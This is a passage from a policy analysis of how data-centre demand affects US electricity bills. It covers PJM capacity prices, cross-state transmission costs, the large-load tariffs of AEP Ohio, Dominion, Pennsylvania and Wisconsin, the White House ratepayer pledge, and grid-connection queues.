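Prices would have gone higher without a cap. An agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro led to a cap of about $325 and a floor of about $175 for the next three auctions, and all three reached the cap. When PJM simulated the latest auction without these limits, the price rose to $554.72 in most of the region, and the total rose from $16.4 billion to $29.7 billion. The extra $13.3 billion would have bought only 77 MW of additional capacity. Utility Dive reported the monitor's estimate that the cap saved $13.1 billion in the two earlier auctions, which brings the savings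 over all three to about $26 billion. The simulation doesn't show longer-term effects, though. PJM warns that a cap can discourage investment, and owners might have made different offers without one.

### How much of the price is due to data centres

Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $29.4 billion of the cost of the last four auctions to data centres, which is 46% of the $63.6 billion total given by Utility Dive. The monitor calculates the $29.4 billion by comparing each auction with a hypothetical one in which data-centre demand is removed from the forecast and everything else stays the same.

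That comparison assumes that power plant owners would have made the same offers in a world without data centres. This is reasonable for a single auction, since most of the plants already existed, but less so over four auctions. If prices had stayed low, some owners would probably have closed plants, which would have reduced supply and pushed prices up again. The monitor accepts a version of this point. RTO Insider quotes it as saying that supply would eventually have become tight anyway, but slowly enough to give the market more time to react.

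The result also can't be read as data centres' share of the blame, because the same method gives large figures for other causes. For the 2025/26 auction, the monitor found that a new way of rating power plants had raised the total cost by 49.1%, a result PJM (2024) quoted in a sceptical reply. Monitoring Analytics (2024) also found that leaving certain plants out of the supply had raised it by 53.9%. These increases come to about $4.8 billion and $5.1 billion. Adding the $9.3 billion for data centres gives more than $19 billion, but the whole auction cost only $14.7 billion. The curve is so steep that reversing any one of these changes would have lowered the price sharply, so the same dollars are counted under several causes.

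Data centres explain only part of the increase. The monitor estimates that without them the four auctions would have cost $34.2 billion, or about $8.5 billion a year, nearly four times as much as the auction for 2024/25. Part of the remainder may come from the price floor, because the capacity PJM bought for 2028/29 would have cost $8.8 billion even at the floor of $175.

The price limits probably also explain why the cost attributed to forecast data-centre demand in the table fell by a third over the four auctions, even though that demand nearly tripled. Once the price reaches the cap, more demand can't raise it. The extra demand instead makes the shortfall larger, which exposes customers to a higher risk of power cuts that the monitor's dollar figures don't include.

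Utility Dive reported that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centres in the auction for 2027/28 was for data centres that hadn't been built. If they never open, customers will have paid high prices because of a bad forecast. This resembles a stranded cost but is shorter-lived, because each auction sets the price for only one year, while a utility's customers may pay for an unneeded plant for decades. PJM has since tightened its forecasts. It now counts a new customer of 50 MW or more as firm demand only if the customer has committed money and has a contract for electricity service, construction or long-term supply.

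In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost an average of $114.50 per MWh, up from $76.16 a year earlier. Monitoring Analytics attributes $11.11 of the 2026 price, or 1.1 cents per kWh, to the effect of data centres on capacity costs. Zhou and colleagues calculated a similar wholesale increase for Texas, but Texas has no capacity market and the similarity is a coincidence. The $11.11 excludes any effect on the price of energy itself, which rose by more than the price of capacity. Much of that rise came from an exceptionally expensive January, and Monitoring Analytics gives no figure for how much of it data centres caused.

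### Transmission lines that cross state borders

PJM also divides the cost of the region's large transmission lines among the states. If a cluster of data centres in Virginia needs a new line, customers in other states may pay for part of it.

In May 2026, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026), which represents the state's utility customers, asked FERC to find PJM's rules for dividing the cost of transmission projects unjust and unreasonable, and to make refunds possible from the date of its complaint. The office says PJM advanced $22 billion of these projects in three years and assigned $2 billion of that to Maryland. It says this would add $1.6 billion to bills in the state over the next ten years, and that customers would go on paying for decades. Eighty state lawmakers backed the complaint, saying that Maryland suffers more than other states because it is next to northern Virginia's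 data centres (quoted in Utility Dive).

If the complaint is right about who needs the lines, this is cost shifting in the strict sense, because one group of customers caused the expense of building them and another is paying for it. Maryland's regulators can't correct this because they have no power to charge data centres in other states, as the state's members of Congress told FERC in a letter that appears in 97.7 The Bay's *Maryland Democrats Urge FERC to Protect Marylanders from Rising Electricity Costs*.

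The cost per household is smaller than the totals suggest. The letter estimates that the average residential customer would pay about $345 over ten years, which is less than $3 a month. The figures come from an office whose job is to argue for Maryland's customers. A new high-voltage line can make the grid more reliable for everyone connected to it, so Maryland's fair share is probably more than zero. Calculating that share would require an estimate of what each state gains from each line.

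By the summer of 2026, FERC had not settled who pays for network upgrades in PJM. *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026) reported in July that consumer advocates from five states had criticised FERC's order on large customers in PJM for failing to address the question. In the first half of 2026, transmission costs in PJM were only 5.6% higher per MWh than a year earlier, while capacity costs had tripled. The effect of transmission costs on bills will probably grow as more lines come into service.

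### When bills rise and when they fall

A data centre is most likely to lower other people's bills where a regulated utility has spare capacity or can still build cheaply, and where the data centre stays long enough to pay for what the utility builds. Many American utilities were in that position between 2015 and 2024, which makes Watten and colleagues' findings believable for that period. But the findings are a poor guide to places where a new gas plant costs nearly three times as much as it did in 2022.

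Bills should rise where households pay market prices and demand grows faster than anyone can build power plants. PJM is in that position now, and Texas could be by 2030 if developers build even a quarter of what they have announced. Making data centres pay for their own wires and substations does little to prevent this increase. New supply would help, as would data centres using less power at the peak. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, wants data centres either to contract for their own generation or to buy capacity under 15-year contracts in a separate auction, Utility Dive reported. Their demand would then no longer set the price for everyone else. If investors build enough plants, prices should fall again, but that will take years.

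Bills would rise most if a utility built power plants for a data centre that then left. Competitive markets protect ratepayers from that loss, but ratepayers can still end up paying for unneeded transmission lines.

A state can benefit from its own data centres while households across the region pay more because of them. When a data centre opens in Virginia, its payments towards local fixed costs help other customers of the same utility, but the higher capacity price affects the whole PJM region, and customers in Maryland pay for some of the new lines. Watten and colleagues looked for effects on neighbouring states, but their instrument was far too weak there to show whether prices had risen or fallen.

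## Special electricity tariffs and company promises

A utility that builds for a data centre risks the customer never arriving, using less power than it asked for or leaving before it has paid enough. Large-load tariffs move much of that risk to the customer, as the consultancy E3 (2026) explains. For about twenty years, utilities served data centres on the same terms as factories. Those terms fitted badly because a data centre operator can shift its computing to another site and leave the utility with unused equipment, whereas a steel mill can't easily move (Latitude Media, *What happens when the biggest customer on the grid can walk away?*).

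The Smart Electric Power Alliance, an industry non-profit, counted 104 large-load tariffs and service rules, approved or proposed, in 37 states as of 30 June 2026, up from 77 three months earlier (*What is a Large-Load Tariff?*). Lindemann and Haynes found that states approved 29 large-load tariffs in 2025, compared with 14 in the previous seven years.

### What the terms do

The size threshold determines which customers a tariff covers. Pennsylvania's consumer advocate wanted a threshold of 25 MW, partly so that developers couldn't escape the rules by splitting a project into smaller ones. The utilities FirstEnergy and PPL wanted 200 MW, because a low threshold would also cover ordinary factories. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission settled on 50 MW for a single site and 100 MW for several sites close together in *Interconnection and Tariffs for Large Load Customers* (2026).

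Before a data centre opens, the main risk is that the utility builds a substation for it and the developer then cancels. AEP Ohio requires developers to agree to repay all the construction costs if they cancel or delay by more than 12 months. Pennsylvania's regulators recommend charging a customer for any network upgrade that the utility wouldn't have needed "but for" that customer. Suppose a data centre requires a $100 million upgrade that also brings neighbouring customers $30 million in benefits. Under this rule the data centre pays $100 million, whereas a rule based on benefits would charge it $70 million. The only exception is for upgrades the utility had already planned under a programme the regulators had approved, according to K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff for Large Load Customers* (2026).

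A data centre may take years to fill with chips after it opens. A ramp-up schedule sets how quickly the customer's contracted capacity must grow, so that the customer can't reserve a gigawatt, use a tenth of it and keep others waiting for the rest. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* sets the minimum at 50% of the full amount in the first year, 65% in the second, 80% in the third and 90% in the fourth.

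The minimum demand charge applies when a customer stays but uses less power than it reserved. Utilities usually bill large customers separately for energy, measured in kilowatt-hours, and for demand, the highest rate at which they drew power during the month. The demand charge pays for equipment that has to be big enough for that peak. With a minimum, the utility bills the customer for a set share of its contracted capacity even if its actual peak was lower, which makes the tariff a take-or-pay contract. Latitude Media compared 25 tariffs for data centres and found that the minimum averaged 79% of contracted capacity.

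Long contracts and exit fees protect against a customer leaving early. If the customer goes bankrupt and can't pay the exit fee, the utility can draw on collateral, which is cash or a guarantee. The highest collateral requirement in Latitude Media's comparison was $1.5 million per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a gigawatt.

### One bill, at full and at half use

Suppose a data centre contracts for 1 GW, the minimum is 80%, and the demand charge is $15 per kW a month. The least it can owe in a year is:

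1,000,000 kW × 80% × $15 × 12 months = $144 million

If the customer's demand peaks at 400 MW, it still pays $144 million. Without the minimum it would pay $72 million, and the utility would have to recover the other $72 million from somebody else. If demand peaks at 900 MW, the minimum has no effect and the customer pays $162 million. The electricity itself costs extra in every case.

A half-empty site therefore pays much more per MWh. If it runs steadily at 400 MW, it uses 3.5 million MWh a year, and the demand charge adds $41 to the price of each, compared with about $21 at 800 MW. But a customer that reserves 1 GW and never needs more than 800 MW pays nothing for the other 200 MW, which would bring in $36 million a year at full price. Unless the utility finds another use for that capacity, its other customers pay for it.

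Under AEP Ohio's terms, a customer of this size has a minimum of 85% and a contract that runs for up to four years of ramp-up plus eight more. At the same assumed price of $15, the minimum charges over twelve years total $1.66 billion. The customer must post half of that, $830 million, as collateral when it signs. It is exempt only if it has a credit rating of at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's, and holds more than $8.3 billion in cash, ten times the collateral.

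The same customer could first leave at the end of the ninth year, by paying an exit fee of 36 months of minimum charges, or $459 million. It would owe the same amount in minimum charges if it stayed for the contract's last three years, so it is committed to the full $1.66 billion from the day service starts.

### Ohio, Virginia and Pennsylvania compared

Dominion Energy, the main utility in Virginia's data-centre region, will apply its new GS-5 rate class from January 2027. WYDaily (2025) reports the minimum charges, and the Thomas Jefferson Institute's *The SCC Decides* quotes the contract terms from the regulators' order.

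| | AEP Ohio | Dominion GS-5, Virginia | Pennsylvania model tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since July 2025 | Starts January 2027 | Guidance, May 2026 |
| Size threshold | 25 MW | 25 MW | 50 MW, or 100 MW for several neighbouring sites |
| Contract length | Ramp-up of at most 4 years, plus 8 years | 14 years, including ramp-up of at most 4 years | Ramp-up of 3 to 5 years, plus at least 5 years |
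| Minimum demand | 85%, less for customers under about 117 MW | 85% for wires, 60% for generation | 80% |
| Cost of leaving early | 36 months of minimum charges, after five years at full capacity | All minimum charges left in the contract | Unrecovered construction costs or up to five years of minimum charges, whichever is greater |
| Collateral | Half of all minimum charges | Yes | Full cost of connection and network upgrades, reduced as the project advances |

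The tariffs differ partly because the utilities sell different things. In Ohio and Pennsylvania, customers can buy electricity from competing suppliers, so the utility mainly needs to recover the cost of its wires. Dominion also has to recover the cost of power plants, but its minimum charge covers only 60% of the generating capacity a customer contracts for. If a customer contracts for 1 GW and uses 400 MW, it pays for 600 MW of generating capacity, and Dominion has to sell the 400 MW not paid for or recover its cost from other customers. Regulators rejected a request from the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, for contracts of 20 years instead of 14, and largely rejected the industry's proposals for softer terms than Dominion's.

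Pennsylvania's terms are the least certain. Utility Dive describes the order as nonbinding, and the terms don't bind anyone until a utility files its own tariff and the commission approves it. The model tariff is written for customers that connect to the distribution system. Most gigawatt campuses bypass that system, so it isn't clear how many of the largest sites the tariff will reach.

AEP Ohio also bars customers from reselling grid capacity at a profit. A customer that reserved too much can ask the utility to transfer up to a quarter of it to another data centre and avoid some or all of the exit fee. Both companies must attest that no money changed hands beyond the cost of the transfer. Without that rule, a speculator could reserve capacity cheaply and sell it to a lab that needed power quickly.

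### Two disputes in Wisconsin

We Energies, Wisconsin's largest investor-owned utility, builds or buys power plants to supply data centres, so the sums at risk are larger there. The utility proposed a tariff for customers above 500 MW, with an option to pay only 75% of the cost of a plant. In April 2026 the state regulator, the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin, lowered the threshold to 100 MW, set a minimum term of 15 years and removed the 75% option (*PSC Overhauls We Energies' Data Center Tariff*, 2026). A data centre now subscribes to a plant, paying its full cost in return for the electricity and the revenue from selling any surplus.

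A customer that pays for a power plant cares where it is built. We Energies wanted the plants serving data centres to be in eastern Wisconsin or Michigan's Upper Peninsula, and argued that longer distances would make power cuts more likely. Ratepayer advocates objected that this would shut out cheaper wind power from states such as Iowa and Minnesota. Regulators removed the restriction, but We Energies left it in the contract it sent to Microsoft for a campus at Mount Pleasant. In June, Microsoft asked the regulators to reopen the case and correct this and other errors. They declined, and Microsoft signed the contract unchanged on 16 July.

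When *Mount Pleasant data center contract retains power plant provision* (Kiefer, 2026) reported the discrepancy in August, We Energies said it would follow the regulators' order rather than the contract. A commission spokesperson said the law required both companies to do so. Households had less at stake than Microsoft, which pays for the plants. But the case shows that a tariff has legal force, so a utility and its customer can't privately agree to terms that the regulators have rejected.

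The other dispute was about collateral. Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Vantage are building a campus at Port Washington that needs 1.3 GW in its first phase. Wisconsin requires collateral from any data-centre operator rated below A-, and Oracle was rated BBB. Oracle said the collateral could exceed $7 billion and cost more than $100 million a year to maintain, according to BTW Media's *Oracle could face $7bn collateral for Wisconsin data centre*.

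We Energies sided with Oracle, arguing in its petition that Oracle would have to lose tens of billions of dollars in value before other customers suffered any loss (quoted in Kiefer, 2026, *Wisconsin Regulators Refuse To Loosen Data Center Rules, Oracle Files Lawsuit*). The regulators left the rule in place. S&P then cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, one step above junk. In August, Kiefer (2026) reported in *Oracle Drops Lawsuit Opposing Wisconsin Data Center Credit Rules* that the company had dropped its lawsuit. He attributes the weak rating largely to Oracle's borrowing for AI and its dependence on OpenAI. The collateral therefore protects Wisconsin households if OpenAI can't pay Oracle, although OpenAI doesn't post it. It also makes building harder for companies with less money or weaker credit.

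### What happened to demand in Ohio

Ohio has the clearest record of what happens after a utility adopts strict terms. AEP Ohio had stopped accepting new data centres in 2023. Tomich (2026) reported in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* that 50 customers were asking for 30 GW by the summer of 2025. The utility's Ohio customers together have needed 8 to 10.5 GW at recent peaks.

When the tariff took effect, developers had to request and pay for a formal study, which they did for 36 sites with a combined demand of 13 GW. AEP Ohio then offered them contracts, and they signed for 5.6 GW. By February 2026, more than 24 GW, about 81% of the original demand, had dropped out.

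About 17 GW of that disappeared at the first step, where a developer only had to show that it controlled a site and pay a fee of at most $100,000. A developer that could afford a large campus wouldn't give up over that fee, so many of these requests were probably speculative or for projects the same developers were also pursuing elsewhere. Developers dropped the other 7.4 GW when they saw the contracts. Some of those projects may have been real, but their owners couldn't post the collateral or didn't want to commit for twelve years.

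The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Ohio, argues that the tariff could drive data centres to other states. If so, part of the fall reflects lost investment rather than a corrected forecast. Testing this would require tracing the missing projects to see how many opened elsewhere. *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026) reported in October that contracted large demand had still risen by 22% to 84 GW across all the states served by AEP Ohio's parent company, mainly because of a single 10.4 GW data centre in Ohio. That site would need about as much power as all of AEP Ohio's customers have used at their peak.

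Ohio's manufacturers doubt that the forecast fell at all. Their association's president, Ryan Ausberger, said AEP had given the 30 GW figure to the media but never used it for planning, and that AEP hadn't changed what it told PJM about future demand, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks* reported that AEP Ohio told regulators the smaller figure would now go into PJM's transmission planning. If Ausberger is right, the tariff has so far done little to lower the forecast-driven capacity prices that households pay.

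The tariff also covers less than a third of the demand under contract. AEP Ohio had signed contracts for 12.2 GW before the tariff took effect, and those customers are exempt from the new terms for now. If they use less than they reserved, the new minimum charges don't protect ratepayers.

### Protection against departure but not scarcity

A data centre can meet every term of its tariff and still raise household bills by making electricity scarcer. Minimum charges and exit fees recover the cost of equipment, but in the Texas model by Zhou and colleagues, most of the increase in household bills remained even when data centres paid for all the new lines.

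Ohio's utility regulator has tried to keep the cost of powering large data centres separate from households' bills. Households there that don't choose a supplier get a default service, for which AEP Ohio buys electricity at auction. If a large data centre switched back to this service, its demand could raise the price for everyone on it. In August 2026 the regulator ordered AEP Ohio to buy power for such a data centre separately and charge it the entire cost (PUCO, 2026). The data centre must also give 180 days' notice. The order protects households from a sudden jump in the cost of their default service, but not from a general shortage, because the separately bought power still comes from the same regional power plants.

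Tariffs can do more where the utility owns power plants. Under Wisconsin's rules, a data centre that adds demand also pays for new supply, which makes a shortage less likely. In Pennsylvania, the consumer advocate wanted to limit connections to data centres that bring enough capacity to offset their demand. Constellation, which owns power plants, called such a requirement discriminatory and said it would make the shortage worse. The regulators decided not to require new generation, partly because they thought the question was outside the scope of a model tariff.

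Latitude Media criticises regulators for largely ignoring another remedy, which is to make data centres use less power when supply is short. Most of the tariffs it examined have no mechanism for this. It cites research suggesting that targeted cuts on 15 days a year could free up 6% to 17% of total system capacity.

A minimum charge also gives little protection if the commission has set the rate below the cost of serving data centres. Louisa Eberle of the Regulatory Assistance Project, a non-profit that advises regulators, told Utility Dive that many states had adopted safeguards without yet deciding how to divide costs among customers. Virginia is one of them, and its regulators have told Dominion to review that division before its next rate case in 2027. The Piedmont Environmental Council expects no real relief on household bills until then.

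### The White House pledge

On 4 March 2026 seven companies signed a promise to keep data centres from raising household bills. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* names them as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI (now SpaceXAI). Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), they agreed to:

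- build, bring or buy new power supply for their data centres and pay its full cost;
- pay for all the upgrades to power lines and other delivery equipment that their data centres require;
- negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay them whether or not they use the power;
- hire and train local workers;
- work with grid operators and, where possible, make backup generators available in emergencies.

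The first promise goes further than most tariffs because it addresses the scarcity of electricity. If each company added as much dependable supply as it used, prices wouldn't need to rise. But the Pledge has no deadline. If a data centre opens four years before the plant meant to supply it, households could pay higher prices in the meantime without any company clearly breaking its promise.

The document also sets no penalties and assigns nobody to check compliance. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) calls the promise a guarantee and declares it national policy, but the companies are to negotiate their rates "voluntarily". Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative, argues that the Pledge "does nothing to help consumers" because states control retail rates, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Ratepayer Protection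 Pledge*.

State regulators can enforce the same terms by writing them into a tariff or approving them in a contract. The Pledge may help them do that, since a company that has publicly agreed to pay for unused power can't easily tell a state commission that such a requirement is unreasonable. PUCO's chair, Jenifer French, cited the Pledge when announcing the Ohio order on default service. Peskoe is right about the Pledge's legal force but may understate its usefulness in negotiations.

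### Anthropic's separate promise

Anthropic, which is not among the seven, had made its promise to cover grid upgrades and price increases in February. It says it will pay for the upgrades through higher monthly electricity charges and work to bring new power plants online to match its demand. Until those plants are running, it will work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its data centres raise prices, and then cover that amount. This addresses the problem of timing more specifically than the Pledge does, but a utility or regulator could hold Anthropic to the promise only by putting it into a contract or tariff.

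The commitment doesn't set out a method for the estimate, and the result could depend almost entirely on which method is used. In PJM's latest capacity auction, the price was at its cap and the region was 6.8 GW short, so taking a single 1 GW data centre out of the forecast wouldn't have changed the price. By that test, the site cost other customers nothing. Every company could show the same for its own site, but PJM's market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the auction's cost to 21.5 GW of data-centre demand taken together. A proportional share for a 1 GW site would be about $290 million a year.

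A payment through the local utility can lower bills only in that utility's area, but customers across PJM's region pay the higher capacity price. Neither Anthropic's commitment nor the Pledge explains how a company would compensate a household several states away.

### Leased sites

Labs rent much of their computing, so it matters whose data centres a promise covers. Anthropic makes its commitments directly for sites that partners develop for its own work, which probably include those Fluidstack is leasing for it. Where Anthropic leases capacity in an existing data centre, such as SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, it says only that it is exploring ways to address the effect on prices.

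The Pledge refers to the signatories' own data centres and to places where they build, and doesn't mention leasing. SpaceXAI, the landlord at Colossus 1, signed it, so its promise should cover that site even while Anthropic uses all the chips. Abilene is less clear, because Oracle and OpenAI both signed but the companies that own the buildings did not. Oracle could reasonably call Abilene its own data centre when announcing new capacity, but say it belongs to the landlord when asked to pay a bill.

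An electricity tariff avoids this problem because it applies to whoever signs the contract with the utility.

### What companies have done so far

The Pledge doesn't oblige the signatories to publish anything about their progress, so the evidence comes from individual deals and disputes. Microsoft's contract in Wisconsin fits the Pledge's terms well, because Microsoft will pay for new plants under a separate rate for 15 years. Oracle, by contrast, sued to avoid posting security for its payments three months after promising to pay whether or not it used the power. The Pledge doesn't mention collateral, so the lawsuit didn't break it. But if Oracle became insolvent, its promise to pay would be worth little to Wisconsin's ratepayers without collateral.

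Some signatories had resisted similar terms. According to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the settlement that became AEP Ohio's tariff and proposed an alternative that would have left households with more of the cost. The Counsel represents households, so the companies would no doubt describe their alternative differently. They had wanted shorter contracts and more flexible ramp-up terms.

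Data-centre companies have also given money to help people who struggle with their bills. *Data centers donate to AEP Ohio bills fund* (Donaldson, 2026) reported in August 2026 that five owners would contribute $18 million to an existing assistance programme. *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit* (Shillcock, 2026) put the funding from five companies at $8.4 million, enough to help about 21,000 people. Even the larger sum is far below $290 million, a single gigawatt's proportional share of one auction's cost. The contributions are also charity, and go to customers in need whether or not a data centre raised their bills. Pennsylvania's model tariff would make such contributions a regular charge, from $250,000 a year for the smallest covered customers to $1 million for those of 500 MW or more.

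### Why a lab might want to pay more

These costs are small compared with the cost of waiting. In the earlier example of a one-gigawatt site, idle chips and buildings cost their owner about $600 million a month. The whole $144 million minimum charge equals about a week of that idle cost. Even the $290 million share of capacity costs would add only 3.5% to the site's yearly cost of $8.2 billion.

Strict terms can also shorten the wait. When 24 GW of requests drop out, the utility has fewer projects to study and can plan around customers that have put money down. AEP Ohio now aims to finish its studies in 45 to 60 days. A lab with a real project benefits if it can afford the deposit and rivals that were only holding a place in the queue leave because of it.

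Public consent has practical value too, because the commissions that set electricity rates also approve power plants and power lines. When Wisconsin's regulators approved the We Energies tariff, Commissioner Marcus Hawkins said he doubted that the utility and the transmission company would have changed their position on transmission costs without "large and loud engagement" from the public. A company that offers early on to pay may avoid some of that opposition and the resulting delay.

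But a lab has reason to prefer its own promise to a strict tariff. It can choose the experts who estimate its effect on prices, and it can revise the promise if it runs short of money. A customer that signs AEP Ohio's contract for a gigawatt would owe $1.66 billion at the assumed price even if it never used any power.

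## Waiting for a grid connection

A large-load tariff sets what a data centre owes its utility, but not when it gets power. Under the earlier assumptions, each month of waiting costs the owner of a finished 500 MW site full of chips about $300 million. The length of the wait depends on how utilities and grid operators study requests from new customers, and on whom they connect first when power is short.

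### Power plants queue, data centres apply

Power plants and data centres connect to the same transmission lines through different procedures. The developer of a power plant joins the interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for the grid operator to study and connect them. PJM studies plants in batches and makes each developer pay for the network upgrades its plant needs. The nuclear company Oklo said missing a batch would delay a 750 MW project in Virginia by at least 18 months, but FERC refused to order PJM to take the project back, according to *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project* (Howland, 2026).

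PJM has added some faster routes to a grid connection. One is for up to ten projects a year, each of at least 250 MW and able to start within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects*). Another lets a new plant take over the connection rights of one that is closing.

A data centre applies to its local utility for a grid connection. PJM, the regional grid operator, has no queue for large customers and learns about them from utilities' forecasts. PJM (2026) explained this when 12 utilities presented their latest requests in September. Of the projects due in the next few years, PJM counts only those with a firm commitment, and it counts later projects at less than their full size because they are less certain (PJM, 2025).

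This means nobody ranks the region's data centres in order. Two utilities can each agree to serve a new campus without either checking that the region has enough power plants for both. A data centre can therefore get its substation on time and still add to a shortage, because the plants that would supply it are waiting in the other queue.

### A 500 MW site from application to switch-on

Suppose a developer wants 500 MW from AEP Ohio, the utility whose tariff the previous section described. The process would go roughly as follows:

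1. **Application.** The developer tells the utility where the site is, how much power it needs and how quickly demand will grow. It shows that it controls the land and pays a study fee of at most $100,000.
2. **Study.** Engineers simulate the network with the extra 500 MW, including at times of peak demand and with an important line or transformer out of service. They look for equipment that would overload and places where the voltage would fall too far. AEP Ohio aims to finish in 45 to 60 days.
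3. **Upgrades.** The study produces a list of what to build and what it will cost. A site this large usually needs its own substation and may need new high-voltage lines. New transformers can take about three years to arrive.
4. **Agreement.** The developer signs a contract and the utility starts building. At the demand charge assumed earlier, the developer would post $415 million in collateral unless it qualified for an exemption.
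5. **Switch-on.** The utility tests the equipment and connects the site, which can take up to four years to reach its full contracted demand.

The grid-reliant sites that Phillips-Robins and colleagues studied took an average of 25 months to open their first phase. That is shorter than the wait for a new transformer, so the faster projects probably use spare capacity at an existing substation, or equipment ordered before the developer applied. A site that needs a long new transmission line can wait much longer.

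### Why developers ask for more than they will build

A developer that needs 500 MW can't know which utility will be able to supply it first. Applying to five utilities on AEP Ohio's terms would cost at most $500,000 in fees, and opening a month earlier can be worth $300 million, so it makes sense to apply to all five and withdraw from four. If each utility includes the request in its forecast, the five forecasts together show 2.5 GW of demand for one 500 MW data centre. Other applicants have no customer and hope to sell a site that comes with a promise of power.

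In Ohio, a fee and proof of site control were enough to remove about 17 GW of requests. These requirements screen out applicants with no land or money, but a serious developer can easily afford to meet them in several places.

Collateral is a stronger deterrent, but a weaker one than its size suggests, because a company with good credit can get a bank to guarantee the money for a small annual fee. Oracle estimated that about $7 billion of collateral in Wisconsin would cost more than $100 million a year, or roughly 1.5%. At that rate, $415 million of collateral would cost about $6 million a year, and a rich developer could hold several places in the queue at once. It would be much more reluctant to sign five contracts if it would then owe construction costs on the four it didn't use.

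FERC's suggested rules for PJM combine these methods, with non-refundable application fees and requirements that become stricter at each stage of the study, according to PJM (2026). Raising them gradually makes sense because developers don't know the cost of connecting until the study is done, so a very large deposit at the start would deter real projects too. Later withdrawals also do more damage, since engineers may have to redo the studies of other projects that assumed the upgrades would go ahead.

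### From 6,800 MW to perhaps 630 MW

Doubtful requests can also lead a grid operator to buy power plants that nobody needs. PJM planned an emergency purchase of new supply, the Reliability Backstop Procurement, to make up the 6,831 MW shortfall in its last capacity auction.

Under PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), suppliers would offer capacity from new power plants, or from customers newly willing to cut their demand, at a price fixed until 2043. If the ordinary capacity auction paid less than a supplier's price, customers would make up the difference. PJM would accept an average price of up to $555 per MW-day. At that average, if the auction price stayed at $325, customers would pay an extra $230 per MW-day, or about $570 million a year for 6,800 MW.

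In early November, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW, because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). At the same prices, customers would pay an extra $53 million a year. PJM hasn't adopted the estimate and plans to settle the final target in April 2027.

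If the lower forecasts are right, customers narrowly avoided committing to pay for up to 15 years for supply meant mostly for data centres that wouldn't be finished in time. But utilities also have a reason to forecast too little. Under PJM's latest plan, each area's share of the bill depends on how much firm growth its utilities report, so reporting less reduces that share. Some of the data centres left out of those forecasts may also arrive a year or two late, after PJM has passed up the chance to buy supply for them.

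### Who goes first when power is short

A grid operator that can't serve every applicant can connect them in the order they applied. PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, proposed something similar in November 2025, when it asked FERC to have PJM connect large data centres only when there were enough lines and power plants to serve them reliably. RTO Insider describes the idea as a queue for large customers. Households would be well protected, because new data centres would wait for supply instead of competing for it.

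But a queue rewards whoever files first, which encourages speculative requests. Data centres could also wait years for power plants that other companies have to build. OPSI (2025), which represents PJM's states, said the monitor's approach would conflict with many tariffs that state regulators had already approved. FERC denied the complaint.

Another method is to give priority to customers who bring new supply. The supply has to be new because a data centre that signs a contract with an existing plant takes electricity that somebody else was using. MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, planned a fast route for plants that would be built beside a large customer and send no power to the wider grid (Climate Solutions Law, 2026). Exporting no power makes a plant easier to study. The customer pays for the plant and waits for it to be built, so this method suits companies with plenty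 of money.

The remaining method is non-firm service, which connects customers sooner if they accept being cut off when power is short. Firm service is planned to be available at all times. If a data centre can stop drawing power in the few hours a year when demand peaks, the utility can connect it before finishing every upgrade. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that a large data centre taking full service in PJM would probably have had to wait for all the upgrades, but interim non-firm service lets it start while work continues.

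These methods can be combined. PJM's board wanted large customers to choose between bringing their own supply and accepting power cuts. A data centre could then open on non-firm service and switch to firm service when its own power plant was ready.

### How much demand short cuts could make room for

The best-known estimate comes from Duke University's *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025). Norris, Profeta and colleagues used hourly demand data for 22 parts of the American grid, which together account for about 95% of national peak demand. They calculated how much constant new demand each part could add without exceeding past peaks, if the new customers cut back whenever total demand would otherwise have gone higher.

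| Share of yearly use the new customers give up | New demand the grid could add |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 98 GW |
| 1% | 126 GW |

With a 0.5% cut, a 500 MW site would lose the equivalent of 44 hours at full power a year, though in many of the affected hours it would have to cut only part of its demand. The research on targeted cuts that Latitude Media cites is broadly consistent with this.

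The Duke figures are more of an upper limit than a plan. They leave out overloaded transmission lines, which can keep power from reaching a site even when the region has plenty. They also assume that plants which met past peaks can run for many more hours, and that every new customer cuts back when asked. PJM already has less reserve than it wants, so it can supply less new demand than its past peaks suggest.

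Brief power cuts would cost a data centre's owner little compared with a delay in connecting. Hardware and buildings for the 500 MW site cost about $3.9 billion a year on the earlier assumptions, so cuts that wasted 0.5% of that would cost about $19 million a year. If the chips are ready, connecting a month sooner saves more than fifteen years of such cuts would cost. If the owner hasn't bought the chips, a month's delay costs about $35 million, which is still nearly as much as two years of cuts.

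### Whether AI training can stop for an hour

Developers can pause training without losing much work, because they regularly save the model's state as a checkpoint and restart from the last one when something fails. Meta reported in its 2024 paper on Llama 3 that training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, mostly because of faulty hardware, but was still productive more than 90% of the time. A few planned stops a year would add little to the lost time.

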